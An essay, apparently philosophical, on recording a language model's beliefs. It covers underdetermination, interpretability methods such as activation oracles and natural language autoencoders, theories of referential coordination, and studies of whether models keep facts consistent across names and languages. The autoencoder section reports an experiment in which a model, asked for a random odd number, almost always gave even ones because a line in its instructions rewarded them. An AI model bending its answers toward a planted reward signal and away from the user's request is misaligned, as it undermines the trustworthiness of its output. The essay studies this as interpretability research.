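Incompatible interpretations can fit an agent equally well, a point Davidson developed from W. V. Quine. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this problem of *underdetermination* to logging an agent's attitudes. If so, there may be no single sequence of attitudes to recover, and so no single correct log, and what a log contains will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints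 strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

Some of this underdetermination disappears when we can look inside the system. If an assistant recommends an umbrella, it may expect rain and aim to keep us dry, or expect fierce sun and aim to keep us in the shade. We can't tell which from the recommendation, but a good probe for rain might settle it. We can also separate "true" from "believed by most Westerners" by testing statements on which most Westerners are wrong. But in Quine's best-known example, a foreign word that people use whenever a rabbit appears could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Any state that correlates with one correlates with the other, so no probe could separate them.

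For many purposes this wouldn't matter, because either translation would lead us to expect the same behaviour, but it matters more for counting beliefs. One log of the stargazer's thoughts could record every belief as being about Venus, while another kept separate entries for Hesperus and Phosphorus. We could better predict which conclusions she will draw from the second log. But the second log is the correct record of her *contents* only if contents depend on the inferential connections between her beliefs, and defenders of the object-based theory deny that they do.

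### Turning activations into words

Three recent methods come closer to an open-ended log, because they produce words that nobody specified in advance. The most limited is the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes in the activations for one token at one layer and gives out a ranked list of words that those activations dispose the model to say, either immediately or later. The formula is:

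lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

*J* is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in *h* would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and for later ones. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts to capture what *h* tends to make the model say across different contexts. Norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the researchers asked a Claude model to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

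The lens is a fixed calculation, which leaves little room for fabrication, but the range of content it can express is narrow. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its word lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. Anthropic's researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. The lists also don't show how the words fit together, which is the problem Chalmers raised about concepts. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the space of representations that the lens picks out from the cognitive space it is meant to approximate.

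According to *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, a model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact about Spanish. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes the fact available for explicit report and flexible reasoning. An intervention through the lens disrupted only the second route. If we count by content, there is one state, but an experimenter can disrupt one part of its role and leave the other intact.

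*Activation oracles* answer in whole sentences. An oracle is a copy of the model, further trained to answer ordinary-language questions about one or more of the original model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the activations into the oracle's processing at placeholder tokens. They trained oracles to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, to classify texts with questions such as "Is this statement true?", and to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals.

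That is a large improvement, but the oracle is still wrong on most attempts. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case we learn about the text but not about how the model interpreted it. Better training data reduced the vagueness and invention, but Bauer and colleagues say their improved oracles still hallucinate frequently. Asking repeatedly helps identify the more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time in their set-up, compared with 94.3% when they kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Fewer than one case in five passed that filter.

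A *natural language autoencoder* takes one activation vector and, without being asked a question, produces a description a few short paragraphs long. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer turns the activation *h* into text, and the reconstructor is trained to recover *h* from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction, which favors text that preserves what was in the activation. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery.

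The descriptions can reveal something like a mistaken belief. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before it did so, the autoencoder's descriptions described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples, with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

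The researchers also tested whether the model used the content that the autoencoder described. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then took the autoencoder's description at one token, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This suggests that the description captured what the model represented about the reward, though the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

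Individual claims in these descriptions are much less reliable. Given a text about Korean history, the autoencoder may correctly describe the theme but name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes over details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text, but have no such check for claims about what the model believes. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something the original model never represented.

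*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt by showing underdetermination in practice. Two very different descriptions of the same activations can do almost equally well at the task the autoencoder is trained on. Training starts from summaries written by another model, and the experimenters replaced these with deliberately implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, over 99% of the autoencoder's statements were still implausible, but it recovered the activations almost as well as a normal one. The experiments used a fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

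Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the information was not in the exact wording. But a code that used dogs to stand for baking would also survive translation. The best evidence that a description is right therefore comes from outside the autoencoder, such as when the researchers found the faulty training examples or changed the model's behaviour by editing the text.

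### What a model takes to be true and what it attributes to others

Even if we could describe the content of an internal state perfectly, that description wouldn't settle whose belief it was. Suppose a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and a user mentions that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model has to represent that the final is in Los Angeles, at least as something James believes, without accepting it.

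Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, found that models can answer with James's belief when asked where the final really is, and with the truth when asked what James believes. These errors occurred in several model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. To look for the cause, they used Mechanist, an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments, to study small models whose developers had released versions from throughout training.

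*Attention heads* are separate units within a layer that each move information between tokens. In the model Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on questions about what someone else believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 0.71. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on questions about the other person's belief rose to 1.00. Neither change did much to harm the model's general ability to predict text, and switching off random heads had little effect. The model could report other people's beliefs early in training, but learned only gradually to keep to the facts when someone disagreed with them.

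The perfect score suggests that the three heads normally bring in the model's own knowledge, even when the question is about James. Wang and colleagues also improved the answers by detecting which kind of question the model faced and amplifying the matching heads. In Pythia-1B this gave a net gain of 8.8%, compared with 3.1% from adding a hint to the prompt. In a larger model the gain was only 3.5%, and it is not yet known whether the division is as clear in the much larger models people use today.

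These experiments show that a model can handle its own knowledge and another person's belief by partly separate mechanisms. The two may still be stored in the same place, because the heads may only select which information reaches the answer. The experiments also leave open whether the difference is one of content. We could describe the model as representing a single content, that the final is in Los Angeles, and taking a different attitude to it when the belief is James's, or as representing a different content, that *James believes* the final is in Los Angeles. A probe for the final being in Los Angeles might respond in either case, so we would also have to test how the model uses the information before counting it among the model's own beliefs.

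## Coordination between thoughts about the same thing

Suppose a truth probe marks "London is pretty" and "London is a port" as true in each of two models, but only one model suggests London when a user asks for a pretty port. A list of what each state represents would be the same for both models. According to a family of views called *relationism*, the models can still differ in what they believe, because belief also depends on how the states about London within each model relate to each other. This relation is called referential coordination, or coordination for short.

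### Two systems with the same contents

Suppose systems A and B each have one state representing that London is pretty and another representing that London is a port. A represents the city in the same way in both states. B learned the first fact in French, under the name "Londres", and the second in English, and has never connected the two names.

A can infer that something is both pretty and a port:

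pretty(*a*), port(*a*), therefore ∃*x* (pretty(*x*) ∧ port(*x*))

B's states have the form pretty(*a*) and port(*b*), and the conclusion doesn't follow from them without the premise that *a* = *b*. That premise is true, since both letters stand for London, but B doesn't have it.

At some point A simply has to treat two thoughts as being about one thing, without a further premise saying that they are. García-Carpintero (2025), in *Coordination*, is among those who object that a regress starts if we suppose that A relies on an identity premise too, one too obvious to mention. Suppose A needed the premise that the city in its first thought is the city in its second. To use it, A would have to take the premise to be about the same city as the two thoughts. If that took further premises, A would need still more premises to apply those, and would never reach the conclusion.

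Gray sets out the philosopher Kit Fine's notation for the difference. We list the contents, number each occurrence of London, and then group the occurrences that the thinker represents as the same.

- Contents of A and B: ⟨London₁, is pretty⟩, ⟨London₂, is a port⟩
- Coordination in A: {{London₁, London₂}}
- Coordination in B: {{London₁}, {London₂}}

There is only one London, and the numbers mark where it occurs. In the diagrams below, a double line stands for coordination.

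```
System A                        System B

is pretty ---- London₁          is pretty ---- London₁
                  ‖
is a port ---- London₂          is a port ---- London₂
```

"A can draw the inference" might mean that A has the ability to draw it or that A has the right to. Goodman and Gray argue in *Mental Filing* that coordination gives a thinker the right. A might have the right but reason too poorly to reach the conclusion, and B might reach it by a lucky guess. When a model fails to combine two facts, it may be bad at combining facts in general. Before attributing the failure to a lack of coordination, we would have to check that the model succeeds with equally difficult pairs that it learned under a single name.

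Coordination also connects beliefs with desires. In Goodman and Gray's example, someone who believes that Hesperus is visible and wants to see Hesperus decides to look at the sky. If she instead wants to see Phosphorus, she has a reason to look up only if she also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

If B learned that Londres is London, it could draw the inference, but it might still differ from A. Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, describes Brown, who believes that the singer Bob Dylan is Robert Zimmerman but doesn't know he is from Minnesota. Someone tells her either "Dylan is a Minnesotan" or "Zimmerman is a Minnesotan", and then adds that Dylan is not Zimmerman after all. If she accepts all this, her answer to "Is Zimmerman a Minnesotan?" will depend on which name she heard, even though she believed at the time that both names belonged to one man. Similarly, if B learned the identity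 and later gave it up, it could again divide its two facts about London between the two names. A has no such division to return to, so if it came to suspect that there were two cities, it would have to work out which fact belonged to which.

### Why the difference may not lie in either thought

A follower of Frege can accept all of this. On the usual Fregean view, A's thoughts are coordinated because they involve the same mode of presentation, while B's are uncoordinated because they involve different ones. Whether two thoughts are coordinated then depends on what each is like by itself.

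Gray explains the disagreement by comparing soulmates with married couples. Two people are soulmates if their personalities match, even if they have never met. But we couldn't work out from their personalities whether they are married, because that depends on what has happened between them. Relationists hold that coordination is like marriage, so describing two thoughts separately couldn't settle whether they are coordinated.

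Fine argues for this by imagining a woman at the centre of a perfectly symmetrical universe. She meets identical twins, one on her left and one on her right, and names both of them "Bruce" at the same moment. Everything she thinks about one Bruce she also thinks about the other, yet she takes them to be two people. Critics reply that she sees them from different perspectives, since they are on opposite sides of her.

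James Pryor's example avoids this reply. He imagines Flugh, a creature with many eyes on separate stalks, whose experiences don't combine into a single visual field. Flugh has two exactly similar experiences of a plain sphere, with no sense of where one sphere is in relation to the other. There is only one sphere, but Flugh can reasonably wonder whether there are two. A Fregean could say that Flugh has two exactly similar modes of presentation. But then the modes no longer explain why the experiences are uncoordinated, since nothing distinguishes the modes except that there are two of them.

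The Flugh example is fanciful, but a shop's database can easily contain two identical records for one customer. If the program doesn't link them, it may send her two catalogues, and we couldn't find out why by reading either record.

In Kripke's story, Peter takes Paderewski the musician and Paderewski the statesman for two people, which raises a different problem for Fregeans. His thoughts might differ because he picked up the name on two occasions, so Pryor changes the story to have Peter hear everything in one conversation and later come to believe in two men through a failure of memory. The thoughts now have the same source but are still uncoordinated.

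These arguments don't rule out every account of modes of presentation, and relationists limit their claims. Richard Heck, for instance, allows that the difference between thinking "I am on fire" and thinking that a certain person is on fire may need another explanation. But for ordinary thoughts about a city or a singer, it is hard to see what modes of presentation would add once we know what the thoughts are about and which of them are coordinated.

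### Fine's coordinated contents

Fine holds that coordination is part of what thoughts and sentences mean. He starts with variables in mathematics. "*x* > 0" and "*y* > 0" seem to mean the same, since the choice of letter is arbitrary. But "*x* > *x*" and "*x* > *y*" differ in meaning, because no number is greater than itself. If *x* and *y* mean the same, it is puzzling that replacing one with the other can change the meaning of the whole. Fine answers that the letters mean the same individually, but the pair *x*, *x* differs in meaning from the pair *x*, *y*. Both occurrences of *x* must take the same value, whereas *x* and *y* can take different values.

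He treats names similarly. Each name means its bearer, so "Dylan" and "Zimmerman" have the same individual meaning. But the meaning of "Dylan is taller than Dylan" normally also requires the two uses of the name to refer to the same person. The meaning of "Zimmerman is taller than Dylan" does not require this, although both names refer to the same man.

On this theory, we can't work out everything a thinker believes by considering her thoughts one at a time. Suppose she has four thoughts about Dylan. We might know how the first two are related, and how the last two are, without knowing whether the first is coordinated with the fourth. Chalmers's proposed log of an AI system's attitudes would have the same entries for systems A and B if it recorded only what each attitude represented, so it would also need links between the entries.

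### Two beliefs with one content

*Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) also appeals to relations between thoughts but keeps those relations out of the thoughts' content. The argument begins with Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but isn't personally affected. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a neighbour he was very fond of, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Clemens was Twain.

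If a belief is just a relation between Fred and a content made up of a person and a property, then he already believed what the grocer told him, so we can't explain his grief by saying that he came to believe it. Heck thinks we have to say that Fred acquired a new belief, but that belief needn't have a new content. He may have two beliefs with the same content, each with its own connections. As McCullagh (2017) points out, this argument relies on the premise that a belief's psychological role is at least part of what makes it the belief it is.

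The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested that psychology could treat such cases as exceptions to its laws. Heck replies that they are far too common for that. Heck once saw a cat outside that looked very much like Joe, an indoor cat, and took a minute or two to realise that it was Joe. Recognising something typically involves connecting what we see with something we already know about, so a psychology that excluded these cases could hardly explain recognition.

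Heck calls the connections between beliefs *formal*, meaning that they hold between the states that carry contents, not between the contents themselves. Similarly, "*Fa*, *Ga*" differs in form from "*Fa*, *Gb*" even if *a* and *b* name the same thing. Fodor's version of the idea is that two thoughts are coordinated when they contain the same word in an inner language. Heck's view doesn't require an inner language, and it leaves open what produces the relations.

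Gray points out a drawback of Heck's view. We usually explain people's actions by *what* they believe and want, but on this view we must also mention how their minds carry those contents. Heck argues that such explanations can still be psychological. The drawback seems even smaller for a language model, since researchers can examine the states that carry its contents. But the model must have enough internal structure for formal relations to exist, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Jiahai Feng's work on how models bind names to countries is one place to start.

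Pryor represents thoughts as *mental graphs*, networks of points and lines. A point stands for one way the thinker has an object in mind, and lines attach properties to a point or relate it to other points. A thinker can have two points for the same object. System A has a single point for London with two properties attached, while B has two points with one property each. If B learned that Londres is London, it would gain an identity line between its two points but would still have both.

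### Mental files, and filing without files

According to François Recanati, a thinker opens a *mental file* on an object and adds information as she learns more about it. She can combine two facts without an identity premise if they are in the same file. A file is about the object its information comes from, not whatever object the information fits, so a file on London could be full of mistakes and still be about London. System A keeps its two facts in one file, while System B keeps them in separate files.

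This comparison raises the question of when two files are the same. Recanati proposed that each file depends on one *epistemically rewarding* relation, roughly a way of getting information from an object, such as watching it or knowing its name. Goodman and Gray test this with the example of a birdwatcher who follows a bird across the sky, notices its yellow bill and then its tail, and concludes that it is a yellow-billed cuckoo. A week later she recognises the bird, sees that it is healthy, and infers that some yellow-billed cuckoo is healthy. She got the earlier information by watching the bird and the later information by recognising it, so by Recanati's rule the two belong in different files. But the second inference seems just as direct as the first.

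Recanati replied that what matters is whether the information is in the same file when she draws the inference, since the contents of an old file can move into a new one. Goodman and Gray point out that if this is right, a file's survival over time doesn't help explain why the inference is legitimate. They then argue that the file she has at that moment doesn't explain it either. If someone swapped the contents of the top and bottom drawers of a real filing cabinet, the cabinet would represent the same things as before, because it matters only which cards are together. They conclude that we should keep the idea of filing, the activity of coordinating information, but stop treating files as things in the mind. In *Mental Filing, Continued…*, they extend the proposal to how beliefs and other attitudes last over time.

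Dropping the files also removes a puzzle about counting. If beliefs are entries in files, the belief that London is larger than Paris could go in the London file, the Paris file or both, and if it goes in both, the thinker might have two beliefs. In Pryor's graphs, that belief is one line between two points.

*Files are mental particulars* (Tałasiewicz 2022) defends files against Goodman and Gray's view that they are dispensable. One reason to keep files is that a thinker's readiness to combine certain thoughts must have a cause, and a file could be that cause. Goodman and Gray can accept that there is a cause, since they claim only that we can't derive coordination from what each thought represents on its own. But for someone who wants to repair a model, the cause may be the most useful thing to find. If everything the model had learned about London depended on a single internal record,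 an engineer could change that record, whereas with only a pattern of links there might be no single place to intervene.

### Does Fine's theory need relational meanings?

Language seems to be *compositional*, in that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. This helps explain how we understand sentences we have never heard. Fine says his theory gives up this principle. In his view, "Cicero is Cicero" and "Cicero is Tully" differ in meaning, although they have the same structure and the two names have the same meaning. Pickel and Rabern argue in *Does semantic relationism solve Frege's puzzle?* that he has misdescribed his own solution.

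They build the theory for variables and find that its simplest form fails. That form assigns to a series of variables all the combinations of values they can take together. The pair *x*, *y* can take the values 7 and 3, but the pair *x*, *x* can't, because a repeated variable must keep the same value. This rule gives the wrong meaning for "∃*x* F*x* ∧ ∃*x* ¬F*x*", which means that something is F and something is not F. If every *x* had to have the same value, the sentence would mean that a single thing is both F and not F, which is impossible.

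Fine therefore adds a *coordination scheme*, a list of which occurrences are linked. In this sentence, the first two occurrences of *x* are linked to each other, and so are the last two, but there is no link between the pairs. "R*xx*" and "R*xy*" now differ in meaning because the first has a link that the second lacks. Without that link, they would mean the same thing. If we count the scheme as part of what we interpret, the meaning of the whole again depends on the parts and their arrangement, so the semantics is still compositional.

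Pickel and Rabern say the same about names. Fine accepts that Peter can sensibly ask "Is Paderewski Paderewski?", so using a name twice isn't enough to coordinate the two uses. Coordination also depends on whether the speaker takes them to be the same. That information goes beyond the words, and it distinguishes "Cicero is Cicero" from "Cicero is Tully" without any special rule for combining meanings.

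If Pickel and Rabern are right, Fine's theory is less radical than he thought, but systems A and B still differ in coordination. Their argument does make it more pressing to explain where the links come from. A logician can draw the links in a formula, but something about a thinker has to supply the links between that thinker's thoughts, which brings Fine's view closer to Heck's.

### Reports with three names

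Scott Soames raised an objection about the way we report beliefs, which Park (2025), in *Debates on Semantic Relationism*, sets out. Compare two reports:

1. Tom believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. Tom believes that Venus is Phosphorus.

Tom might accept "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and reject "Venus is Phosphorus". Most people would then call the report "Tom believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus" true and "Tom believes that Venus is Phosphorus" false. But if the content of a belief consists of objects, properties and the coordination within the sentence, both reports attribute the same belief to Tom, because in each the planet Venus occurs twice, without coordination, in the identity relation.

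Fine replied in 2010 by looking beyond the single sentence. He considered everything that anyone has ever expressed and put coordinated occurrences of an object in the same group. The uses of "Hesperus" form one group, those of "Phosphorus" another and those of "Venus" a third. He treated each group as a *token individual*, so the two reports involve different token individuals, and one can be true while the other is false.

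Ángel Pinillos objects with the case of Betty, who overhears Peter say "Hesperus is a planet" on two occasions. She believes him both times, but doesn't know whether he was talking about the same thing. By her own account she has two beliefs, but Peter's two remarks express exactly the same token proposition. Park answers that Betty doesn't fully understand the remarks, and that we can infer a belief from someone's assent only if she understands what she is assenting to. This protects Fine's theory, but Betty seems to understand "Hesperus is a planet" fully, and most of us couldn't say whether two strangers who mention "Paderewski" are talking about the same man.

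Pinillos's own solution makes the truth of a report depend partly on how the reporter assumes the believer thinks of the object. Park replies that some obviously true reports would then be false. A student who slept through a lecture might think that Aristotle taught Plato, assume that his classmate Sally thinks so too, and say that she believes Aristotle was a Greek philosopher. Sally does believe this, but on Pinillos's view the report would be false because she correctly thinks of Aristotle as Plato's pupil.

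Heck warns against confusing questions about belief with questions about the meaning of "believes that". Soames's objection is mainly about belief reports. We can describe the difference between accepting "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and accepting "Venus is Phosphorus" by listing which of Tom's other thoughts each one is coordinated with, whether or not English has a phrase for that difference. Fine's token individuals don't help much in counting a thinker's own states, because they depend on how names work in public and would merge Betty's two beliefs into one.

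### Content, cognition or presupposition

Goodman and Gray think that coordination must be part of what a thinker represents. Suppose Smith believes that Twain is an author. She is entitled to conclude that someone is an author because of what her belief represents. If she also believes, in a coordinated way, that Twain is from Connecticut, she is entitled to conclude that some author is from Connecticut. Goodman and Gray argue that it would be strange if representation explained the first entitlement but something completely different explained the second.

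Someone who regards coordination as a purely cognitive relation could reply that the cases differ. The first inference needs only one premise, so the question of whether two thoughts concern the same person doesn't arise. Formal features also seem to matter in both cases, since logicians classify arguments as valid by their form.

García-Carpintero takes a third position, a form of Frege's view. When someone points and says "He is hungry", she asserts that a certain man is hungry. She also *presupposes*, or takes for granted, that he is the man she is pointing at. García-Carpintero holds that two expressions are coordinated when together they create a presupposition that they refer to the same thing, if either refers at all. He extends this account to thought, where background beliefs play the role of presuppositions.

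Critics object that people can presuppose something without knowing that it is true, whereas anyone who understands a coordinated sentence should know that the expressions refer to the same thing. García-Carpintero replies that expressions can seem to refer to the same thing when they don't. In an example he borrows from Krista Lawlor, Wally points at Udo and says "He needs a haircut". Zach, who is looking at someone else, means to agree and says "He sure does". Zach uses "he" as if it referred back to Wally's "he", but on one plausible reading he has referred to a different man.

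If that is right, coordination doesn't guarantee that two thoughts are about the same thing. This matters for language models because they could make Zach's kind of mistake on a large scale. If a model had merged what it learned about two politicians with the same name, it might readily infer that the one who resigned also won a medal. Its states would be coordinated even though they came from facts about two people.

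The presupposition account also faces the regress, because a presupposition that two thoughts concern one object must itself be about that object. García-Carpintero avoids this by saying that the asserted and presupposed contents are coordinated because they share a single vehicle, such as a particular utterance of "he". He grants that coordination ultimately depends on formal sameness, but insists that this doesn't replace the explanation in terms of presupposition. So his view, Heck's and probably Fine's all need some fact about how the thinker's representations are connected. Researchers can look for that fact in a model without first deciding whether it is part of the content.

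### Mental files for AI systems

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply mental files to an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which rates the risk of loan applicants using a large amount of information about them. It gives an applicant called Lucie a poor score, and the bank takes this to mean that Lucie is high risk. But the name "Lucie" hardly matters to the program's calculations, so perhaps the output means only that *something* with a long list of properties is high risk. On that reading, if some of the information were wrong, the output might not be about Lucie.

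Cappelen and Dever suggest treating the information as a file, which is about Lucie because she is its main causal source. Hattangadi and Schoubye reject this proposal. Cappelen and Dever add that what a file is about can change. They borrow an example from Gareth Evans, in which a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first their use of the name still refers to the man who left, but as they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the main source of the information they associate with the name.

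Something similar could happen to a program that assesses the economy of the United States but comes to rely mostly on data from California. Cappelen and Dever think that what "the economy" refers to in its output would depend partly on what its users want to know. If so, two groups of users might have reason to assign different contents to the same internal state.

They warn that talk of files is deeply metaphorical. Their account explains what a given file is about, but not what puts two pieces of information in the same file. In SmartCredit's case, the bank did this by submitting all of Lucie's data together. A language model learns about London from many separate documents that use different names and languages, and nobody sorts them by subject. Any coordination between its states about London has to come from training.

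### Counting beliefs in a model

Suppose a model has two states representing that London is a port. Questions that use "London" activate one and questions that use "Londres" activate the other, and the model doesn't treat the two states as about the same city. If we count by object and property alone, it has one belief. Heck would count two beliefs with the same content. Pryor's graph would have two points for London, with the property of being a port attached to each, and Recanati would find an entry in each of two files. Goodman and Gray could say that there are two beliefs because the model has two uncoordinated representations of the city. In Fine's notation, the same content would appear twice with no link between the occurrences, which is most naturally read as two beliefs. García-Carpintero could distinguish the two states by what each presupposes.

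These views disagree more about why there are two beliefs than about whether there are two. A harder case is a model that stores the same fact about London in two places but treats both records as being about one city, so that it combines either record with anything else it has learned about London. Counting stored records would still give two beliefs. But Heck counted Fred's second belief separately because of its psychological role, and here neither record has a role of its own. This suggests that two states are the same belief if and only if they have the same content and are coordinated. Coordination alone is not enough, since the thoughts that London is pretty and that London is a port are coordinated but are different beliefs.

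The rule is less reliable when we compare the beliefs of different thinkers. Peter's friend Masha knows that there is only one Paderewski. Suppose Peter believes that the musician is Polish and, separately, that the statesman is, while Masha has a single belief that Paderewski is Polish. She agrees with Peter both times, so her belief seems to be coordinated with each of his. If the rule made her belief the same as each of his, his two beliefs would be the same belief, and they aren't. Pinillos thinks that even within one person's speech, an expression can be coordinated with two others that aren't coordinated with each other, though other philosophers dispute his examples.

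The same could happen with two models if one had a single state for the fact that London is a port and the other had a separate state for each of the city's names. We could say that the models agree about London, and match the first model's state with both of the second's, but we couldn't say which of the second model's two beliefs the first model shares.

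## Whether models connect facts about one thing across names, languages and word order

The footballer Pelé was born Edson Arantes do Nascimento. If a model's states about him are coordinated, it should be able to retrieve the same facts under either name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) use Pelé to illustrate how this might fail in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, and built a dataset, RedirectQA, to find out how often it does.

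### One fact under two names

When a reader looks up "NYT", Wikipedia redirects them to the article on The New York Times. Wikipedia's editors often label such redirects by type, for example as an initialism, a birth name or a misspelling. Nishida and colleagues combined the redirects with 14,672 facts from Wikidata, a public database that includes people's occupations and birthplaces, to make 15,888 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair are about the same fact, but one uses the Wikipedia article's title and the other uses an alternative name.

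They put these questions to 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and several models whose training text is public. When they asked one of the public models, Pythia-12B, for David Guetta's occupation, it correctly answered "DJ". When they asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". Sometimes the model did better with the less standard name, giving the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

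How often a change of name changed the result depended on the type of name:

| Type of alternative name | Example | Pairs | Agreement between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other names and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | Lowest |
| Spelling variants | Nicolas Sarközy for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | Highest |
| Common errors | Christian Ronaldo for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | Usually in between |

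Some names belong to more than one type. Initialisms were especially difficult. Long versions of a name were less difficult, possibly because they contain familiar words. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, but no model was fully consistent.

Consistency figures can be misleading because they count two wrong answers as consistent. In a pilot study with Pythia-12B and an older set of questions, the model was right under one name and wrong under the other in only 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, but it was wrong under both names in nearly half. Of the 7,106 pairs where it was right under the standard name, it was also right under the alternative name in just 60%. When it was wrong under the standard name, it was right under the alternative in only 8%. The two answers are therefore far from independent, though some of this dependence may simply be because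 certain facts are easy to guess under any name.

Nishida and colleagues also looked for a connection between names by counting how often each name appeared in the training text, and how often the person or thing appeared under any name. If a model learned about Jack Back and David Guetta entirely separately, texts about Guetta shouldn't help it answer questions about Jack Back, and only the frequency of the name in the question should affect how well it answers.

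To separate the effects of the two frequencies, they used partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after controlling for a third. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.142 with the total frequency of the person or thing after controlling for the frequency of the name, and 0.074 with the frequency of the name after controlling for the total. For standard names alone, these correlations were 0.148 and about zero. This suggests that a model learns something from texts that use other names, but that what it learns still depends partly on the name.

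These correlations are small, however, and have other possible explanations. Facts about famous people may be easier to guess, and many alternative names share a word with the standard one, such as a surname. A model could link "J. M. Coetzee" to "Coetzee" because the strings look alike, without having a single representation of the author.

### What a test of coordination needs

Pythia-12B may have failed on Jack Back because it learned nothing about that name, because it learned that Jack Back makes records but not that he is Guetta, or because it learned that he is Guetta but didn't use this. We can begin to distinguish these by asking the model for the fact under each name and then asking whether the two names belong to the same person.

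| Fact under the first name | Fact under the second name | Does the model affirm the identity? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | No | It hasn't connected the names |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | It can state the identity but doesn't apply it |
| Right | Right | No | It may have learned the fact twice |
| Right | Right | Yes | It may have a single coordinated state |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes or no | It lacks the fact or can't retrieve it |

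Even the fourth row doesn't establish coordination, because a model that stores Jack Back and Guetta as two separate people might still output that Jack Back is Guetta, as one more fact about them. To establish coordination, we would also have to teach the model one fact under each name and ask a question that requires both facts, with equally hard questions that involve only one name as a control.

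RedirectQA covers the first two columns of the table thoroughly. Nishida and colleagues tested the third column only with Pythia-12B, using questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair of names, they made two false ones by either changing a letter or substituting a similar person or thing. The model answered correctly for 33% of the true pairs and 71% of the false ones, averaging 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly answered "no" whether or not the names matched.

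We can't conclude much from this. Pythia-12B is an old model without the training that makes chatbots good at answering questions, so it may have failed because of the yes-or-no format. Nishida and colleagues also reported the identity results by type of name, without matching them to the individual facts that the model got right under only one name, so we can't tell how many of those cases belong in the first row of the table and how many in the second.

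### Missing facts and failed recall

A model can also store a fact but be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this from not having the fact at all. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, usually about 100 words. If the model could supply the answer, they counted the fact as *encoded*. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, without the passage. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more often than not.

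GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. But when they had to answer immediately, they failed at least one of the four questions for roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. This fell to 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of facts from popular ones, but it could immediately recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

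The passage might sometimes have let a model work out an answer it hadn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. If their interpretation is right, many errors in a test like RedirectQA may be failures of recall. An unusual name may be a poor cue for a fact that the model has stored only once. Similarly, a person may fail to recognize a colleague's married name and then remember what they know about her a minute later, and we wouldn't say that they had two sets of beliefs about her.

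### Facts learned in one language

Changing the language of a question is a broader version of the same test, because it changes the surrounding words as well as the names. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues studied how well multilingual models could retrieve the same facts in different languages, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues found widespread inconsistency. They compared how a model ranked the possible answers to a question in two languages, which can reveal disagreement even when its first choice is the same in both. In 2025 Omer Goldman and colleagues asked models about topics that Wikipedia covered in only one language, and found that even large models struggled when the question was in a different language.

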